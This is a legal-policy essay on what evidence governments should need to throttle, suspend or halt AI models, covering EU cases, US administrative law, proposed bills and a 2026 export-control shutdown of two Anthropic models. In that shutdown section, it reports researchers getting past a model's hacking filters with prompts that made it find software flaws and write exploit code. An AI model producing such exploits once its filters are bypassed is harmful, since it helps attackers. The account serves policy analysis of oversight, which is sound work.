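The Commission came close to using Article 70 in 2024. TikTok had launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain without first submitting the risk assessment that the Digital Services Act requires. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. It suspected a prima facie infringement and saw a risk of serious damage to users' mental health, according to SCL's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok regarding Tiktok Lite*. Commissioner Thierry Breton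 demanded "compelling proof of its safety" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

Two days later TikTok itself suspended the programme, initially for 60 days (IEU Monitoring, 2024). In August it promised never to bring the programme back to the EU, and the Commission made the promise binding 105 days after the case began (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024).

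So the threat of a temporary measure against one feature led to its permanent removal, and the Commission never had to prove that the rewards were addictive. It could easily show that the risk assessment was missing. Users lost little, and TikTok could have contested the case. But a developer might give up a useful AI capability in the same way, to avoid an order the regulator could not have justified for long. Article 93 of the AI Act also lets the Commission make a developer's promises binding and close the case. Regulators should have to publish the evidence behind such a settlement and set a date for reviewing it.

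The Commission had much stronger evidence of harm in the case of Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X. Users had asked Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation and announced that the risks "seem to have materialised" (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It left open the option of interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service", according to a statement carried by IT-Online.

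Despite the low standard of proof, no interim order appears to have followed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, was still waiting for the outcome of the investigation on 3 December. She writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, and found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok as a risk. The Commission may have held back because it thought X had changed enough. It was also under pressure from the US government to enforce the Act less strictly.

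### Should reasonable grounds be enough?

Judging by the earlier hypothetical example, reasonable grounds to believe would be about the right standard for a restriction and a somewhat demanding one for a throttle. In that example, throttling became a better choice than inspection once the probability of danger passed 20%, and restriction became better than throttling above 40%. Judges put probable cause, the American standard nearest to reasonable grounds, at 45% to 50% on average. Reasonable suspicion would be closer to the throttle's 20%, but a throttle burdens many people whom nobody suspects of anything, so officials should have to show them more than a possibility of danger.

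Mistakes are also easier to correct, because a developer can lift a throttle within minutes and restore full service. The model keeps running while the throttle is in place, so investigators can watch what people try to do with it. An official who had to wait for a preponderance of the evidence might be too late to prevent the harm, or get that evidence only because the harm had begun.

A lower standard for milder measures also gives officials a reason to try them first. If throttling a system required as much proof as suspending it entirely, an anxious official might ask for the suspension instead.

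An official who could not justify a suspension might get nearly the same effect by ordering a "throttle" that left the model with 1% of its computing power. Even a throttle ordered in good faith becomes harder to reverse over time, because after three months customers may have moved to a rival and a small developer may have run out of money. Officials also have little reason to lift a throttle, since the public will blame them if something then goes wrong, but few people will notice if they leave it in place too long.

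Interim measures can last for years. In a competition case about AI assistants on WhatsApp, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rivals' earlier access for up to three years while it investigated (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). An order to keep a service open harms users less than an order to slow it down. A three-year throttle could permanently end a model's use, because developers now replace their models within months.

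A regulator might throttle only a few models in a year but block the accounts of thousands of users, most of them without lawyers. Blocking accounts would be the AI measure most like New York's street stops. Reasonable grounds for a block should therefore be facts about the particular user, and the user should be able to appeal without the developer's help.

Apart from those about account blocks, these objections are mostly about measures that last too long or are harsher than their names suggest. Limiting the length and effect of an order would address both problems directly. Raising the standard of proof for the first few weeks would solve neither, and it would make officials slower to act when a mild measure could do the most good.

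### Time limits and a rising standard

A statute should classify a measure by its effect rather than its name. If a throttle or restriction prevents a large share of users from doing what they normally do with the model, it should need the same proof as a suspension from the first day. The regulator could set the threshold at, say, a 50 percent fall in completed work, and the developer would have to report the figures. Officials should also have to add together the effects of separate orders. Otherwise they could slow a model, then close it to foreigners, then disable its coding, meeting only the lower standard each time.

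A first order might last 30 days and require reasonable grounds to believe that a danger exists. To renew it, officials should have to show by a preponderance of the evidence that the danger exists. By then they will have had time to investigate and the developer will have had time to respond, so weak evidence is harder to justify.

Failing to find anything is also evidence. Suppose officials think it 40% likely that a model has a dangerous flaw, and they throttle it for 30 days while testers look. If the flaw exists, the testers have a 70% chance of finding it. If they find nothing, the probability that the flaw exists falls to

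(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6) ≈ 17%.

That is below the 20% threshold for choosing throttling over an inspection. Officials who renewed the order on their original evidence would have a much weaker case than when they issued it. The calculation does not apply if the developer obstructed the testers, and days lost to obstruction should not count towards the 30.

The FRONTIER Act has some of these safeguards. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same use of a model without materially different facts. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless renewed, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. But the bill does not limit the number of renewals or raise the standard for them. Developers may even have less protection at renewal, because their right to a hearing, where the Secretary must produce adequate evidence, applies only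 to the provisional order. A developer facing a renewal could only ask the Secretary to lift the order or sue under the lenient "arbitrary, capricious" test. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order.

A strict time limit would sometimes remove a useful restriction that hardly any user notices, such as a filter on questions about pathogens. Officials should be able to keep such a restriction past the limit if a preponderance of the evidence supports it, with a review every year. But if one model still needs the restriction after a year, other models with the same ability probably need it too, and the agency should propose a regulation that covers them all.

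## Suspending a system before a hearing

Unlike a throttle or a restriction, a provisional suspension makes the whole model unavailable, and it does so before the developer has had a full hearing. For more than a century, American courts have let officials act first and prove their case later, usually on condition that the danger is urgent and a hearing follows soon.

### Rotten poultry and a drugged racehorse

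In October 1906, health inspectors in Chicago told the North American Cold Storage Company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad. The company refused, and the city blocked deliveries to and from its warehouse. The company argued that it should get a hearing before anyone destroyed its property, and that there was no hurry because the poultry was in cold storage. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy bad food without a hearing.

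The owner could still sue the inspectors afterwards, and the inspectors would then have to convince a jury that the poultry had been unfit to eat. This gave them a strong reason to be careful, even though they needed little proof to act. Officials today can usually claim immunity from such suits, so a company's main protection is a prompt hearing.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set the test courts now use to decide when a hearing must be held. Eldridge lost his disability benefits after a state agency concluded, largely from medical reports, that he could work again. He could get a full hearing only after the payments stopped. The Supreme Court weighed three factors: what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake that a further safeguard would prevent, and how much that safeguard would burden the government, including any harm from delay. Eldridge lost,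 partly because medical reports are fairly reliable and he would receive the missed payments if he won his later hearing.

A developer has a better argument than Eldridge on the first two factors. Nobody will compensate it for a mistaken suspension, or its users for the weeks they lose. Tests of a new AI model are also less settled than a medical examination, and the developer may know at once why a result is misleading. The third factor can outweigh both when a catastrophe might happen within hours. But a phone call takes minutes, so it is hard to imagine an emergency in which officials could not at least ask the developer for an explanation.

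In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) the Court considered the suspension of John Barchi, who trained harness horses in New York. One of his horses finished second in a race in June 1976, and a test then found a drug in its urine. Barchi denied giving it the drug and passed a lie-detector test, but the state suspended him for 15 days without a full hearing. The Court held that the expert's test result justified an interim suspension because it gave the state probable cause to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that Barchi had at least been careless. But the Court found the suspension unconstitutional because the law set no date for a hearing and gave the racing board another 30 days afterwards to decide, so a trainer could serve his whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

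Holding the hearing soon after a suspension can prevent large losses. As a rough example, suppose officials think it 60% likely that a model has a dangerous flaw. A flawed model does $20 million of harm on average each day it stays online, while a suspension costs users and the developer $10 million a day. The expected harm of leaving the model online is $12 million a day, which exceeds the cost of suspending it, so suspension is worthwhile. Now suppose that in one out of ten false alarms, the developer could show officials their mistake as soon as they listened. If officials suspend the model at once and hear the developer the next day, instead of 45 days later, they avoid 44 days of needless suspension in 4% of cases (0.4 × 0.1), saving an average of $17.6 million per suspension.

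Holding a one-day hearing before suspending the model would cost only $2 million more than holding it the day after. How soon officials hold the hearing therefore matters much more here than whether it comes just before or just after the suspension. If the flaw did $500 million of harm a day, waiting would cost $290 million, and officials should suspend the model first. When the danger is smaller, there is still a good reason to hold the hearing first, because an official who has just told the public that a model is dangerous may be slow to admit a mistake.

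### Emergency orders in other fields

New York's extreme-risk protection orders, which let a court take guns from someone who seems likely to hurt people, have a different standard of proof at each stage. A judge decides on a temporary order the day someone applies for it, often without hearing from the gun owner, and needs only probable cause. A hearing normally follows three to six business days after the owner receives the order. To get a final order, which can last a year, the applicant must produce clear and convincing evidence. Based on judges' answers in the surveys, the required certainty rises from about 50% to about 75% in little more than a week.

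An AI statute could adopt both the rising standard and same-day access to a judge. It might have to allow more time, because testers may need more than a week to examine a model, but it should allow extra days only while testing is under way.

Mine inspectors have a stronger power. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected part of the mine except the people needed to correct the danger. The Mine Act defines an imminent danger as one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before the danger can be corrected. This definition is better than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending" because it compares the time until the harm with the time a repair would take.

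The operator has 30 days to appeal to an independent commission, which must act quickly but has no fixed deadline. Neither the commission nor a court can lift the order temporarily during the appeal. In *Island Creek Coal* (1993), the commission required the government to show by a preponderance of the evidence that the inspector's conclusion was reasonable. This is easier than proving that the danger was real, as the Chicago inspectors would have had to do. The standard suits a mine, where an inspector can measure the gas and look at the roof and may have minutes to decide. It would suit AI less well if the official had never tested the model. By contrast, a surface mine operator who asks for temporary relief from an emergency closure must get an answer within five days, a system the Supreme Court upheld in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981).

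Aviation law separates the urgency of a case from its merits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's certificate immediately if it declares an emergency. The pilot then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The Board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the pilot can fly until it decides the appeal, which it must do within 60 days. An AI developer might likewise accept that its model needs a repair but deny that the repair must happen before a hearing. An outside body could rule on that point quickly, and far more easily than on the whole case.

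When the FAA grounds a type of aircraft, it faces a problem more like an AI regulator's. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. The two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. On 12 March the FAA said it had found no basis for doing the same, but it grounded the aircraft a day later, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two flights had behaved alike. No third aircraft crashed while the agency waited, but passengers were exposed to that risk. The grounding was meant to be temporary and lasted 20 months. The first decision was arguably too slow, and a statute with a low standard of proof for short suspensions would make that mistake less likely. The long grounding was easier to justify because investigators had by then found a design fault.

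A Florida agency may suspend a licence at once only if it finds an "immediate serious danger" to the public, does no more than the emergency requires, and sets out specific facts in writing. In November 2023 the state's financial regulator suspended the licence of BAM Trading, which runs the crypto exchange Binance.US. BAM's majority owner, Changpeng Zhao, had just pleaded guilty to a federal charge over money-laundering controls at Binance, a separate exchange. In *BAM Trading v. State* (2024) a Florida appeals court quashed the order because the facts in it did not justify an emergency suspension. The court reviews only the order in such cases, so an agency cannot supply better reasons later.

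Zhao's guilty plea conclusively proved a past crime, but it did not establish that BAM's customers were in danger that week. An official regulating AI could make the same mistake by proving conclusively that a developer broke a rule, or that a model has a flaw, without showing why the government has to act before a hearing.

### The FRONTIER Act's provisional order

Section 8(e) of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on a "preliminary determination" that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would not yet need a technical assessment or the written finding that a final order requires. The order would have to describe "with reasonable particularity" what creates the risk and state its preliminary basis. It would take effect as soon as the developer received it. A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million a day,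 and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could face up to ten years in prison.

The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice, a chance to respond and a chance to cure the problem, unless the risk were so imminent that there was no time. In that case, the Secretary would have to explain the urgency in writing when serving the order, and offer the chance to cure promptly afterwards. So a developer that could add a filter overnight would normally get the chance to do so before a suspension affected its users.

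A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The order would lapse seven days after that decision unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. If the Secretary took the full 30 days, an order challenged on the first day could lapse by day 37, while one challenged on the tenth day would reach the 45-day limit first.

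These limits would probably satisfy the courts. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) the Supreme Court upheld a law that could keep a suspended banker waiting 90 days for a decision. But a grand jury had already indicted the banker, so an independent body had found probable cause before the suspension began. Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody outside the Commerce Department would examine the evidence at this stage. The Secretary would issue the order, choose the hearing officer and make the decision.

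No court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on a claim that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. The text seems to leave a loophole, because if the Secretary suspended a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, there would be no final order, and the developer might never get an ordinary review of whether the suspension was lawful. A suspension that long could ruin a product launch. Congress should let the developer go to court once a provisional order ends, however it ends, and should adopt aviation's five-day outside review of whether there is an emergency.

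The bill also sets no standard of proof for the preliminary determination. The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at the hearing, but the hearing could come a month after the model is stopped. Reasonable grounds to believe would be a sensible standard for the order itself, as in *Barchi*, and the hearing should then require a preponderance of the evidence. Under the present wording, the Secretary might need no better evidence after a month of investigation than was enough in *Barchi* on the day of the suspension.

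### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Neither House bill existed in June 2026, so the government used export controls, which normally stop sensitive technology from going abroad.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable, the public version, had filters to block hacking requests. Mythos had fewer filters, and only selected organisations could use it, to defend their own systems. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, soon got past Fable's filters with prompts that led it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

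On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about the bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he brought it up on a call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, not just Anthropic's. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) adds that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback.

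Senior officials met on Friday morning and then spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in three calls. They wanted the model withdrawn. Amodei replied that the bypass was narrow and did not remove the safeguards generally, and he asked for more time and information. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice" (Bloomberg, 2026), to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) reports that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it abroad, so the requirement covered foreign residents, tourists and Anthropic's foreign employees.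 It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

### What officials said they knew

Lutnick's letter cited a fear that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one possible bypass. The company had seen a demonstration and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass.

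A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had checked Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Officials have not published the agency's conclusions. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said the rules did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

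The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a choice. A senior White House official called the export controls a last resort after "begging them for hours". A person close to Anthropic denied this and said officials gave the company a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Both accounts could be partly true. Another person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and reached him within 75 minutes. If so, about four hours passed between the first call and the letter, which is enough time for an argument followed by a short ultimatum, but little time to test anything.

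The government and Anthropic also disagree about whether the company refused to fix the problem. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that it did. A source close to the company denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In the same article, an administration official complained that Anthropic had released Fable knowing that a bypass was possible. Anthropic did know this, and had said publicly at launch that no filter was perfect. But the government had reviewed Fable before the launch, and Anthropic says that officials explicitly approved it.

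The government may have had another reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Axios reported that the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had already cut off its access. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials did not mention Chinese access during the talks about the bypass. If the suspected access was a reason for the order, Anthropic had no chance to respond to it.

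### How the models came back

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. On 18 June four members of Congress, including Obernolte and Lieu, wrote to Lutnick to ask what "evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied, whether it had tested other models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

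The Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. Lutnick had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), although developers need no such approval.

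By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious bypasses. The filter and the promises were real gains, but none of them obviously required taking both models offline for 18 days. During that time, the organisations that used Mythos to find flaws in their own systems also lost access to it.

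### The standard the evidence would have met

The answer depends on which fact the government had to prove.

| Alleged fact | Public evidence | Standard it would probably meet |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could bypass one of Fable's filters | Amazon's report, and a demonstration that Anthropic saw | Clear and convincing evidence |
| The bypass gave attackers a serious new advantage | One working exploit demonstration; an unpublished NSA check; Anthropic's finding that weaker models did the same | Reasonable suspicion |
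| Foreign military intelligence was likely to use the models | The models' hacking ability; anonymous reports of China-linked access to Mythos | Reasonable suspicion for Mythos, perhaps less for Fable |
| The models presented an imminent catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act defines it | No public evidence of a likely attack on that scale | None |

The first fact is certain but proves little about danger, because people can find narrow bypasses in every leading model. The second was the important one. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also reported that the government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of the model comparison,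 but anyone with access to the other models could check it.

It would be unfair to judge officials by those tests, which they did not have on 12 June. They had a report from a respected company, the maker's statement that the model's abilities were dangerous, and perhaps an alarming assessment from the NSA. On the public evidence, they had only a suspicion that Fable was dangerous, but they may have had reasonable grounds to believe it if the NSA found that the bypass unlocked much more than Amazon had shown.

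A suspicion like that can arguably justify stopping a model for a weekend, if the possible harm is grave and a quick test can settle the matter, but the evidence could not support an order with no end date. Anthropic had already named GPT-5.5 as a model that could find the same flaws, and testers could have given it the same code within hours. By Monday officials would have known much more about whether Fable added anything to what GPT-5.5 could already do.

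The way past Fable's filters was an even weaker reason to suspend Mythos. It was almost no evidence about a version that already had fewer filters and relied on careful selection of its users. The suspected Chinese access was a better reason to include Mythos, but checking that one customer, or customers with similar ties, would have addressed it more directly.

The legal test in the export rules is whether there is an "unacceptable risk" that a military intelligence service will obtain the technology, but the rules set no standard of proof. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) considers that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide ban on those grounds unprecedented. As in *Mugesera*, the government also had to be right about the law, however good its facts were. The export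 rules cover the "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a user's questions counts, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce had long advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export.

The June order met few of the conditions that other emergency powers carry. It did not set out specific facts, as Florida requires, or give a hearing date, as *Barchi* requires, and it had no expiry date. Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day, which probably helped end the suspension, but the company had no right to those meetings.

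Officials still see export controls as a way to restrain AI companies. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not cooperate. In October, the Pentagon official Emil Michael argued that export controls can keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent export controls from being used this way again. Under section 8(l), the Act's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

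But Lutnick's letter gave a different ground, the risk of foreign military use. A future Secretary could cite the same ground and avoid the 45-day limit and the hearing. The developer could sue and argue that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, but its model would stay offline while it tried to prove what officials were thinking. Congress could close this gap by applying the same time limit and right to a hearing to any federal order that takes a frontier model away from the American public, whatever the stated reason.

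## Ordering a full halt

A provisional suspension gives officials a few weeks to find out whether a model is as dangerous as it looked. A full halt lasts until the developer meets stated conditions, and it can stop the model's development as well as its use. By the time an official asks for a full halt, testers should have examined the model and the developer should have replied, so suspicion is no longer enough. The main choice of standard is between a preponderance of the evidence, which judges put at about 55% probability, and clear and convincing evidence, which they put at about 75%.

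Suppose officials try to halt ten models over several years. Based on the evidence, the chance of danger is 60% for four of them and 90% for the other six. Under a preponderance standard, all ten halts go ahead, and on average 2.2 are mistakes (4 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.1). If the law requires clear and convincing evidence, only the six halts with stronger evidence go ahead, and on average 0.6 are mistakes. The higher standard therefore spares an average of 1.6 harmless models but leaves 2.4 dangerous ones in use (4 × 0.6), so it is worth having only if a mistaken halt does more than 1.5 times as much harm as leaving a dangerous model in use.

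### When American courts ask for more than a preponderance

The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Charles Steadman, who ran a group of mutual funds, had committed fraud and other violations, and permanently barred him from working with any investment adviser or fund company. He argued that the SEC needed clear and convincing evidence because the penalty was so severe and rested on inferences about his intent. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that holds a formal hearing may impose a sanction only on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence". The Court held that Congress had set a preponderance standard with those words, and that it applied however severe the sanction. The Court relied partly on a 1946 congressional report that had described the words that way.

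The Constitution can still require a higher standard of proof than Congress does. New York had taken three children of John and Annie Santosky into care, and in 1978 local officials asked a court to end the couple's parental rights. State law required a "fair preponderance of the evidence". In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a state needs at least clear and convincing evidence to end parental rights. The parents stood to lose something far more important than money, and the loss would be permanent. The state could spend almost without limit on its case, while parents in such cases are often poor. "Neglect" was also vague enough for a judge's own values to affect the result. And wrongly refusing to end the parents' rights would do less damage than wrongly ending them, because the child would normally stay in foster care.

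A year later, in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Court refused to extend this protection to people accused of securities fraud. Investors who had bought shares and bonds in a Texas motor-racing track that soon went bankrupt sued its accountants, among others. An appeals court required clear and convincing evidence, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It reserved the higher standard for "particularly important individual interests", such as keeping one's children or staying out of a mental hospital, and said that even severe civil penalties need only a preponderance of the evidence where no such interest is at stake. A higher standard would have favoured the accountants over the investors, whom Congress had meant to protect.

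The Court took the same view in *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay. It called preponderance the default in civil cases and listed a few exceptions, including "unusual coercive action" by the government against an individual, such as taking away citizenship.

### Does a model, or the people who use it, deserve the same protection?

A developer facing a halt would struggle to qualify for these exceptions. It would lose revenue and reputation, and a small company with only one model might fail, but Steadman lost his career on a preponderance of the evidence. California case law weakens the developer's position further. State courts there require clear and convincing evidence to revoke a doctor's licence, which takes years of training to earn, but *San Benito Foods v. Veneman* (1996) required only a preponderance for action against a food processor's licence. A frontier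 model also takes years of skilled work to build, but it is a company's product rather than a person's profession.

Users may lose more than the developer does. A halt could take away a blind person's best way of reading documents, or a hospital's tool for spotting dangerous drug combinations. But in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a Philadelphia nursing home had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government stopped paying for care there, even though they might have to move and some feared that the move would harm their health. The Court reasoned that the government had acted against the home and had affected the residents only indirectly. Users of a halted model would be in much the same position.

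Free speech gives opponents of a halt a better argument. The Cato Institute connected the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June to free speech, and American courts are hostile to orders that prevent speech in advance. A halt based on what a model tells people would be easier to attack this way than one based on what it does, such as breaking into computers. But a speech claim does not automatically raise the standard of proof very far. In *Cooper v. Mitchell Brothers' Santa Ana Theater* (1981), a California city sued to stop a cinema's films as a public nuisance, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not require the city to prove obscenity beyond reasonable doubt.

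The Constitution probably leaves Congress free to choose a preponderance standard. The reasons in *Santosky* for a higher standard may still help Congress choose well, although some of them support a lower one for AI. A large developer has more engineers than the Commerce Department and knows far more about its own model, so the government lacks the advantage that New York had. But "imminent catastrophic risk" is vague, much like "neglect", which supports a higher standard. As with the Santosky children, a mistaken refusal to act is tolerable only if something else keeps the danger in check. The 2.4 dangerous models in the example do much less harm if a filter or a limit on users can stay in place after the government loses, but a high standard is much harder to defend if the model goes straight back to everyone.

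### The final order in the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary of Commerce can issue a final order under section 8(f) of the FRONTIER Act only while a provisional order is still in effect. The Secretary must find that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and set out the facts and main reasons in writing. The Secretary must consult the department's Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official. The order must list the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the risk. It lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it based on a new finding.

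Section 8 does not specify a standard of proof for the finding. *Steadman* does not clearly supply one, because it applies to hearings that a statute requires an agency to decide "on the record", and section 8 does not use those words. A court might still apply the usual default, preponderance of the evidence. The Secretary's lawyers would answer that the only standard in the section is "adequate evidence", which the Secretary must show at the hearing on the provisional order. They would add that Congress can hardly have meant to require more for a finding made a few days later.

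Federal contracting rules also use the phrase "adequate evidence", but they require more for the longer measure. An agency can suspend a company on adequate evidence. To debar it, which usually means excluding it from contracts for up to three years, the agency must establish the cause by a preponderance of the evidence, unless a court has already convicted the company or found against it. The FRONTIER Act requires adequate evidence for the short measure but sets no standard for the long one. Adding "by a preponderance of the evidence" to section 8(f) would supply that standard.

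The rule on technical assessments also needs revision. If the Secretary has published methods for judging a risk, the Secretary must apply them to the model before making the finding, but otherwise the finding needs no technical assessment. A Secretary who wants more discretion therefore has a reason never to publish any methods. Congress could set a deadline for publishing them and require an assessment by outside testers until then.

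An order can also halt models that no one has tested. Unless it provides otherwise, it covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on the halted model's outputs. Developers often train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, so an order could halt a developer's next model too. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift the order for the new model, but a better rule would require a separate finding for each model, with its connection to the halted model as part of the evidence.

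The Secretary need not consider the harm a halt would cause. Elsewhere, the bill treats a developer's safeguards as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each, and auditors must apply that test. Section 8 does not mention benefits, so the Secretary could satisfy it by ordering a halt that caused more deaths in hospitals than it was likely to prevent.

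### The petition in Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill addresses almost the same danger. According to Stanciuc, the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in the District of Columbia would make the decision.

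The Commerce Department would have to present its own detailed case to that judge, separate from any independent evaluator's findings, and the judge would not owe deference to either the department or the evaluator. The passages Hashim quotes from the draft do not name a standard of proof. If a statute like this named none, the judge would normally apply the ordinary civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, as *E.M.D. Sales* confirms. That standard is higher than "adequate evidence".

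The complaint that the draft sets the bar too high is therefore less about the formal standard than about who applies it and how. The same 60% case might persuade a Secretary who has already suspended the model but fail before a judge who is new to the matter, hears from the developer's lawyers, and must consider the burden the order would impose.

### The argument over the draft

Hashim argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The draft would prevent state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, so if Commerce failed to persuade the federal judge, nobody else could try. Nathan Calvin of Encode reached the same conclusion. The objection is serious even for someone who supports requiring a judge's approval, because a demanding standard is safer when other bodies can still act if one fails to meet it.

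Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Both statements could be true, because the Commerce Department itself runs the export controls. In that case, the department could either prove its case to a judge or send another letter like the one in June, and most officials in a hurry would send the letter. The draft would then protect Anthropic much less than its critics think.

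Calvin also complained that the judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it alone. Anthropic could reply that the judge would already have considered the latter, because Commerce must first prove a risk to more than 50 people. But that requirement is only a minimum, which a risk of killing 60 people and a risk of killing 60 million would both meet. The quoted wording doesn't require the judge to treat those risks differently when weighing them against the harm of blocking the model.

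A judge might weigh the public interest even though the bill mentions only the developer and users. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a federal labour agency seeking a temporary injunction must meet the same traditional test as anyone else unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. That test includes the harm the applicant is trying to prevent, the hardship to both sides and the public interest. Anthropic's lawyers may have assumed that courts would apply this test and so the bill didn't need to mention the public. That would be a strange assumption in a bill about catastrophes, and a clause requiring courts to consider the public interest would remove the doubt.

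The same case offers some support to Cimino, who wants courts to apply a "meaningful standard". Lower courts had been granting the labour agency's requests if it had "reasonable cause" to believe that an employer had broken the law. The Supreme Court objected that this let the agency win on little more than its own preliminary view. If Congress wants judges to hold the Commerce Department to a lower standard, it will have to write that into the law.

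Mowshowitz raises a problem that no wording on proof can solve. The developer would choose the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the laboratory. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete to offer the least bothersome audit. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finding it, but a lax audit might miss it. The department might then have to meet an ordinary civil standard with evidence collected by an evaluator its opponent had hired. Congress should make sure that the government can get evidence before arguing about whether the threshold should be 55% or 75%.

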